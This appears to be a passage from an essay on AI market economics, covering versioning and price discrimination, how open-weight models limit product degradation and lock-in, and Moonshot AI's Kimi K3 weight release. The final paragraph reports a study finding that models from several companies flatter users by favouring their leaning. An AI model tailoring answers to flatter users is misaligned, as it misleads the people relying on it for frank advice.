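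An open model limits degradation but doesn't necessarily end it. In an earlier example, a provider with 30 high types and 70 low types sold a full version for $85 and a damaged one for $35. Suppose an open model would leave each high type $70 ahead and each low type $30 ahead, after paying someone to run it. The provider could then charge at most $30 for the full version and $5 for the damaged one. It would still sell the damaged version, because it would earn $1,250 from the two versions, compared with $1,000 from selling everyone the full version at $10. But high types would be $70 ahead instead of $15, and low types would be $30 ahead instead of breaking even. The open model would also limit how much the provider could degrade the damaged version, because low types wouldn't buy one worth less than $30 to them at any price.

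Open weights also solve part of the commitment problem. A developer can't change or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded, so people who depend on a particular model needn't lose it, as GPT-4o's users did. Users also don't have to rely on the developer's own service. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days, so that other organisations could run and modify the model. People who use the model through those organisations still have to trust them, since some companies have supplied altered versions of Llama.

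Open models will probably keep protecting users with demanding tasks less than they protect other users. According to Interconnects, closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models greatly reduce the cost of tasks they can already do.

A small gap in capability is also weak evidence of how frank a model is. Conlon and Schwardmann found that models from companies including Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba favoured the user's leaning, and all four of these companies publish open-weight models. An open model can still help someone who wants franker advice, because they or another company can retrain it. But users who haven't noticed the flattery won't look for a franker version.
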